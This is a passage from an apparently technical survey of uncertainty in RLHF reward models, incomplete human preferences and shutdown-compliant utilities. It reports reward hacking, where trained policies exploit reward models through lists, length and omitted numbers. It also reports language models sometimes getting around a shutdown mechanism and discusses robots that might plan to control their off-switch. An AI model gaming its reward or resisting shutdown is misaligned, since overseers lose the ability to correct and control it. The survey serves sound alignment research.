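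It also includes a Bayesian derivation that gives the same formula with both minus signs removed. Disagreement then raises an answer's reward, and with τ = 1 answer A gets a reward of 8.48. This derivation treats the reward as the logarithm of the probability that an answer is optimal, so a small chance of a very high reward has a large effect on the result. A posterior over reward models therefore doesn't make training cautious unless the designer adds a cautious rule for using it.

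### Posteriors and confidence sets

The Laplace approximation is another way, besides an ensemble, to measure how uncertain a score is. It finds the most probable weights given the comparisons, measures how sharply the probability falls around them, and treats the posterior as a normal distribution with that curvature.

Suppose a single weight represents how much people value citations in an answer, and its prior is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The precision, which is the inverse of the variance, then starts at 1. If people are evenly split, each comparison between an answer with a citation and one without adds 0.25 to the precision. After 100 comparisons, the precision is 26 and the standard deviation is about 0.2. If no comparison had involved citations, the standard deviation would still be 1. The standard deviation of an answer's reward is also proportional to the number of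 citations, so it is five times as large for five citations as for one.

The full calculation is too large for a big network, so *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applies it only to LoRA weights, small trainable matrices that engineers add to a network whose other weights stay fixed. Other methods apply it only to the last layer, which gives a mean and a variance for each answer with little more computation than scoring normally takes. These last-layer methods have the same limitation as the garage robot that had no feature for what was written on the paper. If the fixed part of the network represents two answers identically, uncertainty about the last layer can't distinguish them.

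*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) also changes the representation. In this model, each answer activates a set of non-negative factors, and the reward is their weighted sum. Gamma priors on the activations and on the shared weights push most of them towards zero. This is meant to remove superficial factors, such as length, when the model can explain people's choices without them. Duan and colleagues report less reward hacking than with other methods. However, if labellers really do favour long answers, a factor for length helps to explain their choices, so a sparse prior need not remove it.

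A confidence set needs no prior. It contains every reward function that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best-fitting one, and pessimistic training applies maximin across the set. Suppose people compare two styles of answer with a standard answer. Style A wins its only comparison, and style B wins 70 out of 100. If the standard answer scores 0, the best-fitting score for B is 0.85. The best-fitting score for A is infinite, because raising A's score always makes its one win more probable.

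Now suppose the set includes every score that makes the results at least 15 per cent as probable as the best-fitting score does. Style A's score can then be anything above −1.73, while style B's can't be lower than 0.43, so a pessimistic system uses style B.

*Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that a single comparison involving a poor answer can badly mislead many training methods, even when the data cover the good answers well. Keeping the language model close to where it started doesn't prevent this. Eisenstein and colleagues note that a confidence set covers only the uncertainty from having a limited number of comparisons, not the uncertainty about what the network learned in pretraining.

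### The ensemble experiments of 2023

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic test of ensembles on this problem, and its results were encouraging. The researchers replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters, so that they could measure the true reward of every answer. For each of 46,000 prompts, the gold model labelled which answer was better. In one version, the researchers reversed 25 per cent of the labels, because human labellers often disagree at about that rate. They trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on the labels. The members of an ensemble differed only in the starting values of the last layer and the order of the data.

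With 44-million-parameter reward models and N up to 12,500, the ensembles raised the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30 per cent when the labels were accurate and about 75 per cent when they were noisy. As N grew, the gold score never declined under the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did under the mean when the labels were noisy.

With PPO, the two cautious rules reduced the decline but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty (τ = 0.01). A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the gold score. Coste and colleagues also found that, during training with noisy labels, disagreement within the ensemble grew by a factor of about 2.5 when the mean score was the reward, but by only about 20 per cent with the variance penalty. This suggests that the language model trained on the mean was learning to exploit individual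 reward models.

No person judged any of these answers. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for dialogue and one kind of summary, and data labelled for factual consistency for another kind of summary. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and trained five reward models from each language model. This let them compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds with ensembles whose members shared one.

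Judged by a larger reward model, the summaries that best-of-N sampling chose with a single reward model beat those of the original language model 85.3 per cent of the time. By the same measure, the win rate was 87.3 per cent for an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining and 90 per cent for one whose members were pretrained separately. Members with the same pretraining tended to overrate the same answers. Diversity in pretraining mattered more than the rule for combining the members' scores. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum did worse than the others.

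Longer training with PPO still led to reward hacking, though least often with the more diverse ensembles. A separate language model that had never seen the comparisons found more of it than the larger reward model did. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five habits that every member of an ensemble rewarded:

- In dialogue, about half the answers became lists, compared with about 8 per cent of the answers in the human comparisons.
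- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length.
- The same summaries also copied passages about twice as long from the original text.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became much shorter.
- They also left out numbers, which removed one way of being wrong.

If all four reward models in the example gave answer C a score of 9 because it was a list, the standard deviation would be zero and C would win under every rule in the table. The members of an ensemble tend to disagree about hard cases that resemble their training data. Far from that data, where optimisation pushes the language model, they may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

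Ensembles that use less compute can make this problem worse. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) attaches three output layers to one network. With a network of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion, this ensemble did about as well as three separate reward models. But its three output layers share the same pretraining, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that diversity in pretraining helped most.

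### Newer methods and the size of their tests

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares ensembles and Laplace approximations by how often they are confidently right and confidently wrong. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two answers don't overlap. In the example, one standard deviation either side of the mean gives 4.08 to 9.92 for A and 5.32 to 6.18 for B. These intervals overlap, so the prediction isn't confident, and the probability that a person prefers A could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.99. The size of the reward model and the network it started from affected the results most. Most earlier studies started from general-purpose language models, and *RewardUQ* suggests that models already tuned to predict preferences would have worked better.

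Yu and colleagues measure how unusual an answer is instead of how much reward models disagree about it. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for typical answers. Its predictions are poor for unusual answers, and they subtract the prediction error from the reward. The table gives the accuracy of best-of-512 sampling with a 3-billion-parameter language model. They trained the small network only on arithmetic problems.

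| Problems | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| Competition mathematics | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

The penalty helped on every set, but on the last two the best results came from ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer. This works if typical answers are more often correct, but it would pass over an answer that is good because it is unusual, just as the lava robot avoided pots of gold. The test also measured correctness, which is easier to define than what a person values.

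Another approach is to make the reward model itself pessimistic. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) does this with an extra round of training, then trains the language model with no KL penalty. Dropping the penalty led to reward hacking with an ordinary reward model, but with the pessimistic one the language model still produced good answers after moving far from its starting point. A KL penalty would have ruled out that model for its distance alone, regardless of the quality of its answers.

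Distributionally robust training addresses changes in the prompts or comparisons. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) fits the reward model to the worst distribution of comparisons within a fixed distance of the real one. Suppose 90 per cent of the comparisons are about cooking, with an average loss of 0.3, and 10 per cent are about medicine, with an average loss of 0.8. Ordinary training minimises the overall average, which is 0.35. If the worst distribution within the allowed distance is 30 per cent medicine, the average rises to 0.45, with more than half of it from medicine. Robust training therefore gives more weight to the loss on medicine. The method then trains the language model against the worst nearby distribution of prompts, but it uses a single reward function, so it doesn't protect against an error in the score of a particular answer.

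Bayesian methods can also reduce the number of comparisons people have to make. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) has people compare the pair of answers expected to be most informative. Choosing pairs this way helped less as comparisons accumulated and the reward model became more certain. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) instead infers a posterior over rewards from a few examples supplied with the prompt, so a user can redirect the reward model without retraining it.

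These experiments used much smaller models than the ones companies now deploy. The question-selecting method adjusted about 6 million weights in a network of fewer than 40 million. Yu and colleagues found their gains with a language model of 3 billion parameters, and Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles whose members were no larger. Increasing size within that range didn't solve the problem, since reward models of every size gave their own top-scoring answers higher scores than other reward models did. It is not known whether the newer penalties would still work on much larger models.

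Google's published work here is also research, not an account of how it trains its products. Eisenstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research ran their experiments on T5 models and a small version of PaLM 2. They released all 15 pretrained models so others could build diverse ensembles.

Reward models based on preferences have become less central to training. According to Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, reinforcement learning for language models has moved towards verifiable rewards, such as those for correct answers to mathematical problems, which can support much longer training. But no program can check whether a counselling session was kind or a story was good.

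For such tasks, Baldo and colleagues have a language model read samples of the answers during training and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. A second model applies the penalties to every answer. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward score, but performance on outside tests eventually fell. With the penalties, training could run longer and results on those tests improved. The improvement remained even after the researchers retrained the reward model on the bad habits they had found.

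This method can catch an error that a whole ensemble shares, because it doesn't depend on disagreement. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes ensembles as slowing reward hacking without preventing it. It too looks for errors directly, by generating answers designed to fool the reward model, and then adds those answers to the training data. Both methods need another judge, human or machine, that can recognise a bad answer when the reward model can't.

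### Labellers who want different things

More comparisons should reduce the uncertainty that comes from limited data, but they can't remove disagreement between people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the person is or which instructions they followed.

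In their example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college and asks users whether they want to hear about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students in the United States. Suppose 80 per cent of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility from hearing about the grants, while the rest gain 20. The average gain is 3.2, but 80 per cent of the comparisons favour leaving the information out, so the chatbot learns to omit it.

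With more than two options, the reward model doesn't simply follow the majority. If a reward model with no limits on its form fits the comparisons as well as possible, then for every option a,

Σ P(a preferred to b, as predicted) = Σ P(a preferred to b, in the data)

where both sums run over all the other options b. The predicted total rises with the score of a, so the options end up ranked by their average rate of winning. This is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count.

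Suppose 60 per cent of labellers rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model gives B the highest score, although most people prefer A to B. Without C in the comparisons, A would have won. The majority could also make A win by falsely ranking the answers A, C, B, which would lower B's average to 40 per cent.

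Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the ranking matches average value if the hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every option. But in general, no method can recover average values from such comparisons, because they don't record how strongly anyone feels. If the grants were worth only 2 to low-income students, every comparison would still have the same result, but the average gain of 3.2 would become a loss of 0.4.

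Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. In one version, the scores of answer a follow a normal distribution with mean μ(a) and standard deviation σ(a), and

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide distribution fits an answer that often beats much better answers and often loses to much worse ones. The other version gives a probability to each of several fixed scores. In both, the spread represents disagreement, so it can remain wide with unlimited data.

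The researchers first tried this on simulated options numbered from 0 to 1. Each option below 0.8 was worth its number, while each option from 0.8 up was equally likely to be worth twice its number or nothing. Every option's average value therefore equaled its number, but an ordinary reward model followed the Borda count, which ranks options 0.9 and 0.4 equally. The distributional versions correctly gave wide distributions to the options above 0.8.

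They then used a public set of comparisons in which some labellers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. To measure the effect of hidden context, they calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that the answers explain. In the normal version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons and 0.77 for the harmlessness ones, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The method detected the conflict without data on which instructions each labeller had followed.

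The conflict matters for jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving a harmful answer, because a harmful answer can look helpful. The next table shows how often each reward model scored a jailbroken answer above a safe one, and how often it agreed with people about which answer to a harmless prompt was more helpful. The cautious versions score each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution.

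| Reward model | Comparisons | Prefers jailbroken answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

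Learning a distribution helped only when the researchers also used it cautiously. When they used its mean, both versions gave jailbroken answers the higher score more often than the ordinary reward model did. The cautious version with fixed scores did so about half as often as the ordinary model, but its accuracy was two points lower. These figures cover only how reward models rank existing answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues didn't train an assistant on the cautious scores, so the experiment doesn't test whether optimising for those scores would expose new errors in them.

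The cautious score also lets a small group of labellers veto an answer. At the 1st percentile, an answer that 2 per cent of labellers hate can score as badly as one that everybody hates. This veto is useful if the 2 per cent have noticed instructions for a weapon, but it would also suppress accurate information that a few people strongly dislike.

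## When people's own preferences are incomplete

One person can be divided in much the same way as a group of people who want different things. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes someone who has to choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may neither prefer one option nor find the two equally good, in which case their preferences are incomplete.

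A small bonus can distinguish a gap in someone's preferences from a tie. The garage owner from the earlier example puts weight w on keepsakes, and values keeping the papers at 10w and throwing them out at 10(1 − w). If w is 0.5, the options are equally good, and a bonus of 1 for throwing the papers out makes that the better option. A second owner has no single weight, and ranks one option above another only if it is better at every weight from 0.3 to 0.7. At 0.7, keeping the papers is worth 7 and throwing them out is worth 3, so this owner needs a bonus of more than 4 to prefer throwing them out. With a bonus of only 1 for either option, this owner still can't rank them.

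A robot that knows nothing about either owner starts with the same set for both, every weight from 0 to 1. By offering different bonuses, it can narrow the first owner's set towards 0.5. It can narrow the second owner's set to the range from 0.3 to 0.7, but no further, because the range is part of the owner's preferences. If the robot mistakes this range for its own uncertainty, it will keep asking questions that the owner can't answer.

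Tan and colleagues cite experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) and by Nielsen and Rigotti (2023) as evidence that people have incomplete preferences. They conclude that a utility function, which gives each option a single number, can at best approximate what a person wants. Listing all of someone's comparisons would avoid the approximation, but the list would be enormous and would give little guidance about new choices. A more compact alternative is to give each option several numbers, one for each way the person values it.

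### Learning two utilities from one person

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon's *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) shows how a robot can learn such numbers from choices. In their example, each option is a number between 1 and 9. (In an earlier paper, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the number is the amount of butter in a risotto.) A simulated person judges the options by two utilities, which the robot can't see.

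| Option | First utility | Second utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 7.25 | 1.79 |
| 5.2 | 9.10 | 8.88 |
| 6.8 | 9.47 | 3.05 |

When she chooses between 2.8 and 6.8, she picks 6.8, which is better under both utilities. When she chooses between 5.2 and 6.8, she keeps both, because each is better under one of the utilities. In general, she keeps every option that is best under at least one utility, which is Levi's test with utilities in place of priors.

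The robot starts with a Gaussian process prior for each utility, which is a probability distribution over whole curves. It then uses Bayes' rule to rule out any pair of curves that would have led to different choices. After 100 choices among 60 options, the posterior closely matched both hidden curves. More choices would reduce the robot's uncertainty about each curve, but there would still be two curves.

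Choices reveal only the order of the options on each curve, so they can't establish that 5.2 is a good compromise. Moving there from 6.8 loses 0.37 by the first utility and gains 5.83 by the second, but the same choices would also fit a first utility that made the loss enormous.

Benavoli and colleagues use this example to answer critics who say that an AI system should hold a set of probabilities. The robot has one prior and one posterior, and it learns an incomplete preference with them. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that incomplete preferences require a credal set, but it doesn't answer the objection that the prior itself is arbitrary. The designers also assumed from the start that there were two utilities.

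### Supervision as a signalling game

Benavoli and colleagues first study a person with one utility function, before turning to several. They model assistance as a signalling game, in which one player has private information and sends a message, and the other player acts on that message. The person's private information is her utility function and her random errors. Her message is a set of choices between options.

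The robot updates on the message and then compares the status quo with a new action. In their customer-service example, the status quo might be to refund a customer immediately, and the new action to ask for the faulty product back first. As in the off-switch game, it can act, do nothing (here, keep the status quo) or defer to the person, and the results agree too:

| | Robot certain of her utility | Robot uncertain of her utility |
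|---|---|---|
| Person never errs | Deferring ties with the robot's best alternative | Deferring is always at least as good |
| Person sometimes errs | Deferring is never best | It depends on the errors and the uncertainty |

Suppose the robot is certain that the new action is worth 2 more than the status quo, and the person misjudges each option by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. She then picks the better option 92 per cent of the time, so deferring to her is worth 1.84 on average, compared with 2 for acting. If the robot instead expects a gain of 2 with a standard deviation of 3, deferring is worth 2.36, because she will usually reject the action if it is bad. For the same expected gain, deferring is better than acting when the standard deviation of the robot's estimate exceeds about 1.8.

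A robot that maximises expected utility must therefore model its uncertainty to stay under the supervision of someone who makes mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should not use models that give only point predictions. Uncertainty isn't always enough, though, since the robot in the example would still act without asking if the standard deviation were 1. It also isn't the only way to keep a robot under supervision, because an engineer could add a separate rule that makes it ask.

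They also simulated 1,000 people, each of whom sent the robot 30 noisy choices. A robot that used only its single best estimate never deferred, as the proof implies. Robots that computed a posterior sometimes deferred, and using a fast approximation instead of slow sampling made little difference. The robots' model of the person was correct in every run, so the simulation doesn't test what happens when the model is wrong.

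If asking the person makes her any worse off, a robot that is certain of her utility never defers to her, even if she never makes mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues also argue that she has no reason to lie, because the robot is trying to maximise her utility. In their proof, they consider false messages that lead the robot to the worse option. But a truthful message can also do this if it is short, as when the person in the paperclip example made two staples and the robot drew the wrong conclusion.

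### When a person has to pick one

The people who compare answers for training language models usually have to pick one, even if they can't rank them. Benavoli and colleagues model this by assuming that the person puts a weight w on her first utility and 1 − w on her second, and that the weight varies from one choice to the next. Write t for the average weight, τ for its standard deviation, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ for how much better x is than y by each utility. Then

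P(x chosen over y) ≈ Φ((t × Δ₁ + (1 − t) × Δ₂) / (τ × |Δ₁ − Δ₂|))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With t = 0.9 and τ = 0.05, the person in the example picks 5.2 over 6.8 about 79 per cent of the time. She picks 6.8 over 2.8 every time, because 6.8 is better whatever the weight.

Suppose a person is made to rank options she can't rank, and she contradicts herself one time in five. A robot that assumes she has a single utility function will treat the contradictions as errors. If the robot also makes only point predictions, the results of the signalling game imply that it will never defer to her. But she has made no errors, and her answers would have been consistent if she had been allowed to say that she couldn't rank the options.

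Benavoli and colleagues therefore call current alignment procedures "flawed from the start". They prove that forced choices can make a rational person look irrational, but they don't measure how often this happens. Labellers also reverse their choices out of carelessness or because the options are too similar to tell apart. Benavoli and colleagues model the case of similar options separately, by assuming a person can't distinguish two options whose utilities differ by less than a fixed amount.

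To fix this, they let the person leave options unranked. The robot then compares its moves by both utilities, and the person keeps the status quo unless the new action is better. They claim that if she makes no errors, deferring is never dominated, meaning no other move is better by both utilities. This guarantee is weaker than the earlier one because acting without asking may also be undominated, in which case the theorem gives no reason to prefer asking.

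Even the weaker guarantee can fail when the robot is uncertain. Suppose a new action would gain 10 by one of the person's two utilities and lose 1 by the other, and the robot thinks each is equally likely to be the one that gains. If the robot asks, the person sees which utility would suffer and keeps the status quo, so the gain is 0 by both. If the robot acts without asking, the expected gain is 4.5 by both, so acting dominates deferring. The proof treats each utility separately, as if the person could always take the better option by that utility, but she can't when her utilities disagree.

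### An absolute priority for shutdown

Incompleteness doesn't solve the problem of switching a robot off. Benavoli and colleagues cite a proof by Thornley that a robot discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed, and will then try to prevent or cause it. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, in which several language models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes got around a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

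In their own model, every action combines a task with either shutting down or staying on. The robot must never stay on after an order to shut down, and must never shut itself down without one. They also require preferences about tasks to be independent of preferences about shutdown, so an action's total value is the value of its task plus the value of shutting down or staying on. If the second value is the same whatever the order is, the robot can't meet both requirements, because one requires shutting down to be worth more than staying on by a margin larger than any difference between tasks, and the other requires the reverse. The robot must instead receive a bonus for complying with whichever order it is given.

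Suppose each task is worth up to 10. A bonus of 25 outweighs two tasks, but a robot with three tasks left could gain 30 by ignoring the order. If there is no limit on the number of tasks, no finite bonus is always large enough. An infinite bonus doesn't work either. Infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 7, so the robot could no longer rank a good task above a poor one.

Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a lexicographic utility. The robot first compares actions by whether they comply with the order, and compares the tasks only to break a tie. Such preferences are called non-Archimedean, because no number of completed tasks can outweigh one act of compliance.

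This priority has a serious drawback when compliance is uncertain. Suppose a robot has a 99.999 per cent chance of hearing an order to shut down if it clears the garage, and a 99.9999 per cent chance if it stands beside its owner. Under a strict priority, it stands beside its owner, however much the owner wants the garage cleared. Exact ties between probabilities are rare, so the value of the tasks would hardly ever matter. The model avoids this problem because each action in it either complies for certain or doesn't.

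Benavoli and colleagues recognise the difficulty for broader rules. A robot with "do not kill" as its highest priority might refuse to fetch coffee by car, because any drive could kill someone. They think shutdown is easier because the order is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences, for instance by having a pilot ready to take over from an autopilot. Without such preparations, the robot must still obey a mistaken order, no matter what the shutdown interrupts.

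The title of their paper says that safety requires non-Archimedean utilities, but this is true only if the total value of tasks is unlimited. If each later task counted for 10 per cent less than the one before, all future tasks together would be worth at most 100, and a bonus of 101 would be enough. With that bonus, the robot in the garage could do its work, but it would also accept an almost 10 per cent risk of disobedience for a task worth 10, a trade that a strict priority rules out.

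The model also takes the order as given, so it doesn't cover a robot that prevents its owner from giving one. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot that plans ahead might accept a worse result now to control the button later, much as Carey's robots took a path around the switch. They leave this problem to future work, along with how to build a lexicographic utility into a real system.

### Impossibility theorems in population ethics

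Some gaps in people's preferences may remain even after careful reflection. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) uses population ethics, which asks how to compare populations that differ in size and welfare, to argue for incomplete or uncertain objectives. Hospitals and governments already face such questions when they allocate doctors' time or decide whose lives to protect, and they increasingly use software to help.

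One theorem Eckersley uses comes from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. The numbers below illustrate it, where a welfare of 1 means a life barely worth living.

| Population | Why it is at least as good as the one above |
|---|---|
| 1. A million people at 100 | – |
| 2. The same million at 101, and a huge group at 1 | The original people gain, and the new lives are worth living |
| 3. As many people as in population 2, all at 2 | It is equal, and the worst off gain |
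| 4. As many people as in population 3, all at 3 | Everybody is better off |

The last step makes population 4 strictly better than population 3, so population 4 must be better than population 1. But many people believe that some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are all barely worth living. If population 1 is such a population, it is at least as good as population 4, so no complete ranking can satisfy all four conditions.

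A partial ranking can avoid the contradiction, but Eckersley proves that it has to leave at least two of the pairs in the cycle unranked to do so. If it left only populations 1 and 4 unranked, for example, the other comparisons would still imply that population 4 is better.

The alternative is to put a probability on each complete ranking. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violating each condition add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is 1/4 or more. In general, for a cycle of n + 1 conditions, the bound is 1/(n + 1).

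These bounds show how much uncertainty someone needs to avoid rejecting any condition outright, but not that they should avoid doing so. Some philosophers do reject one of the conditions, and even a partial ranking doesn't fully satisfy them all, since it leaves at least two undecided. Eckersley replies that people disagree so much about which condition to give up that it would be irresponsible to build any single answer into a machine. That disagreement is a strong reason not to let a system act alone on such questions, whether or not a correct complete ranking exists.

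Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives would disempower others only if those others threatened a wide range of objectives, whereas agents with certain, open-ended objectives would almost always try to. He doesn't prove either conjecture.

### The case for complete preferences

When the torn garage owner is forced to choose, the robot needs only a probability distribution over complete utilities, with the owner's weight varying between 0.3 and 0.7. Benavoli and colleagues' own model of forced choices is such a distribution. Letting the owner answer "I can't rank these" provides more evidence, but a defender of complete preferences can add a rule for when people give that answer.

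The two accounts can therefore predict the same choices and still recommend different actions. If the robot averages the weights, it gets 0.5, and a bonus of 0.01 is enough to make it throw the papers out. If it treats the range as a gap in the owner's preferences, it leaves the papers where they are or lets the owner decide. The defender's reply accounts for the data, but it doesn't show that the owner would want the robot to average.

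Incomplete preferences can also permit a series of choices that leaves a person worse off. Suppose the robot swaps the letters, worth 10w, for floor space, worth 10(1 − w). The owner can't rank these, so the swap is permitted. Later the robot swaps the space for the same letters with some missing, worth 9w. The owner can't rank these either, so that swap is permitted too. The owner now has letters worth 9w instead of 10w, which is worse for every weight in the range.

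The robot can meet this objection by changing the status quo only when the new option is better at every weight, as the person does in Benavoli and colleagues' game. Every change it makes is then an improvement, and it never makes the first swap. If it must be free to choose between unranked options, it can remember what it has given up and refuse anything worse. It would then refuse the second swap, which a robot with no memory of the letters would accept.

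The rule of keeping the status quo can also leave the robot with no reason to do anything. Eckersley lists several possible responses for an agent that can't rank its options, including asking for supervision, choosing at random and searching for a clearly better option, and concludes that none is ideal. Asking helps if the owner can decide when the choice comes up. Tan and colleagues suggest that people often find a way to trade off their values in a particular context, so an owner who can't rank letters against space in general may be able to when a grandchild needs somewhere to sleep. If the owner still can't decide, the robot needs a rule that doesn't come from the owner's preferences.

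Minimax regret could provide a way to choose. Suppose the robot can also scan the papers, which is worth 6 at every weight. For any weight from 0.3 to 0.7, scanning loses at most 1 compared with the best option, while each of the other two options could lose 4. But this calculation needs both values on a common scale. The robot that learned two utilities from choices knew only how each utility ranked the options, so it couldn't calculate which compromise lost least.
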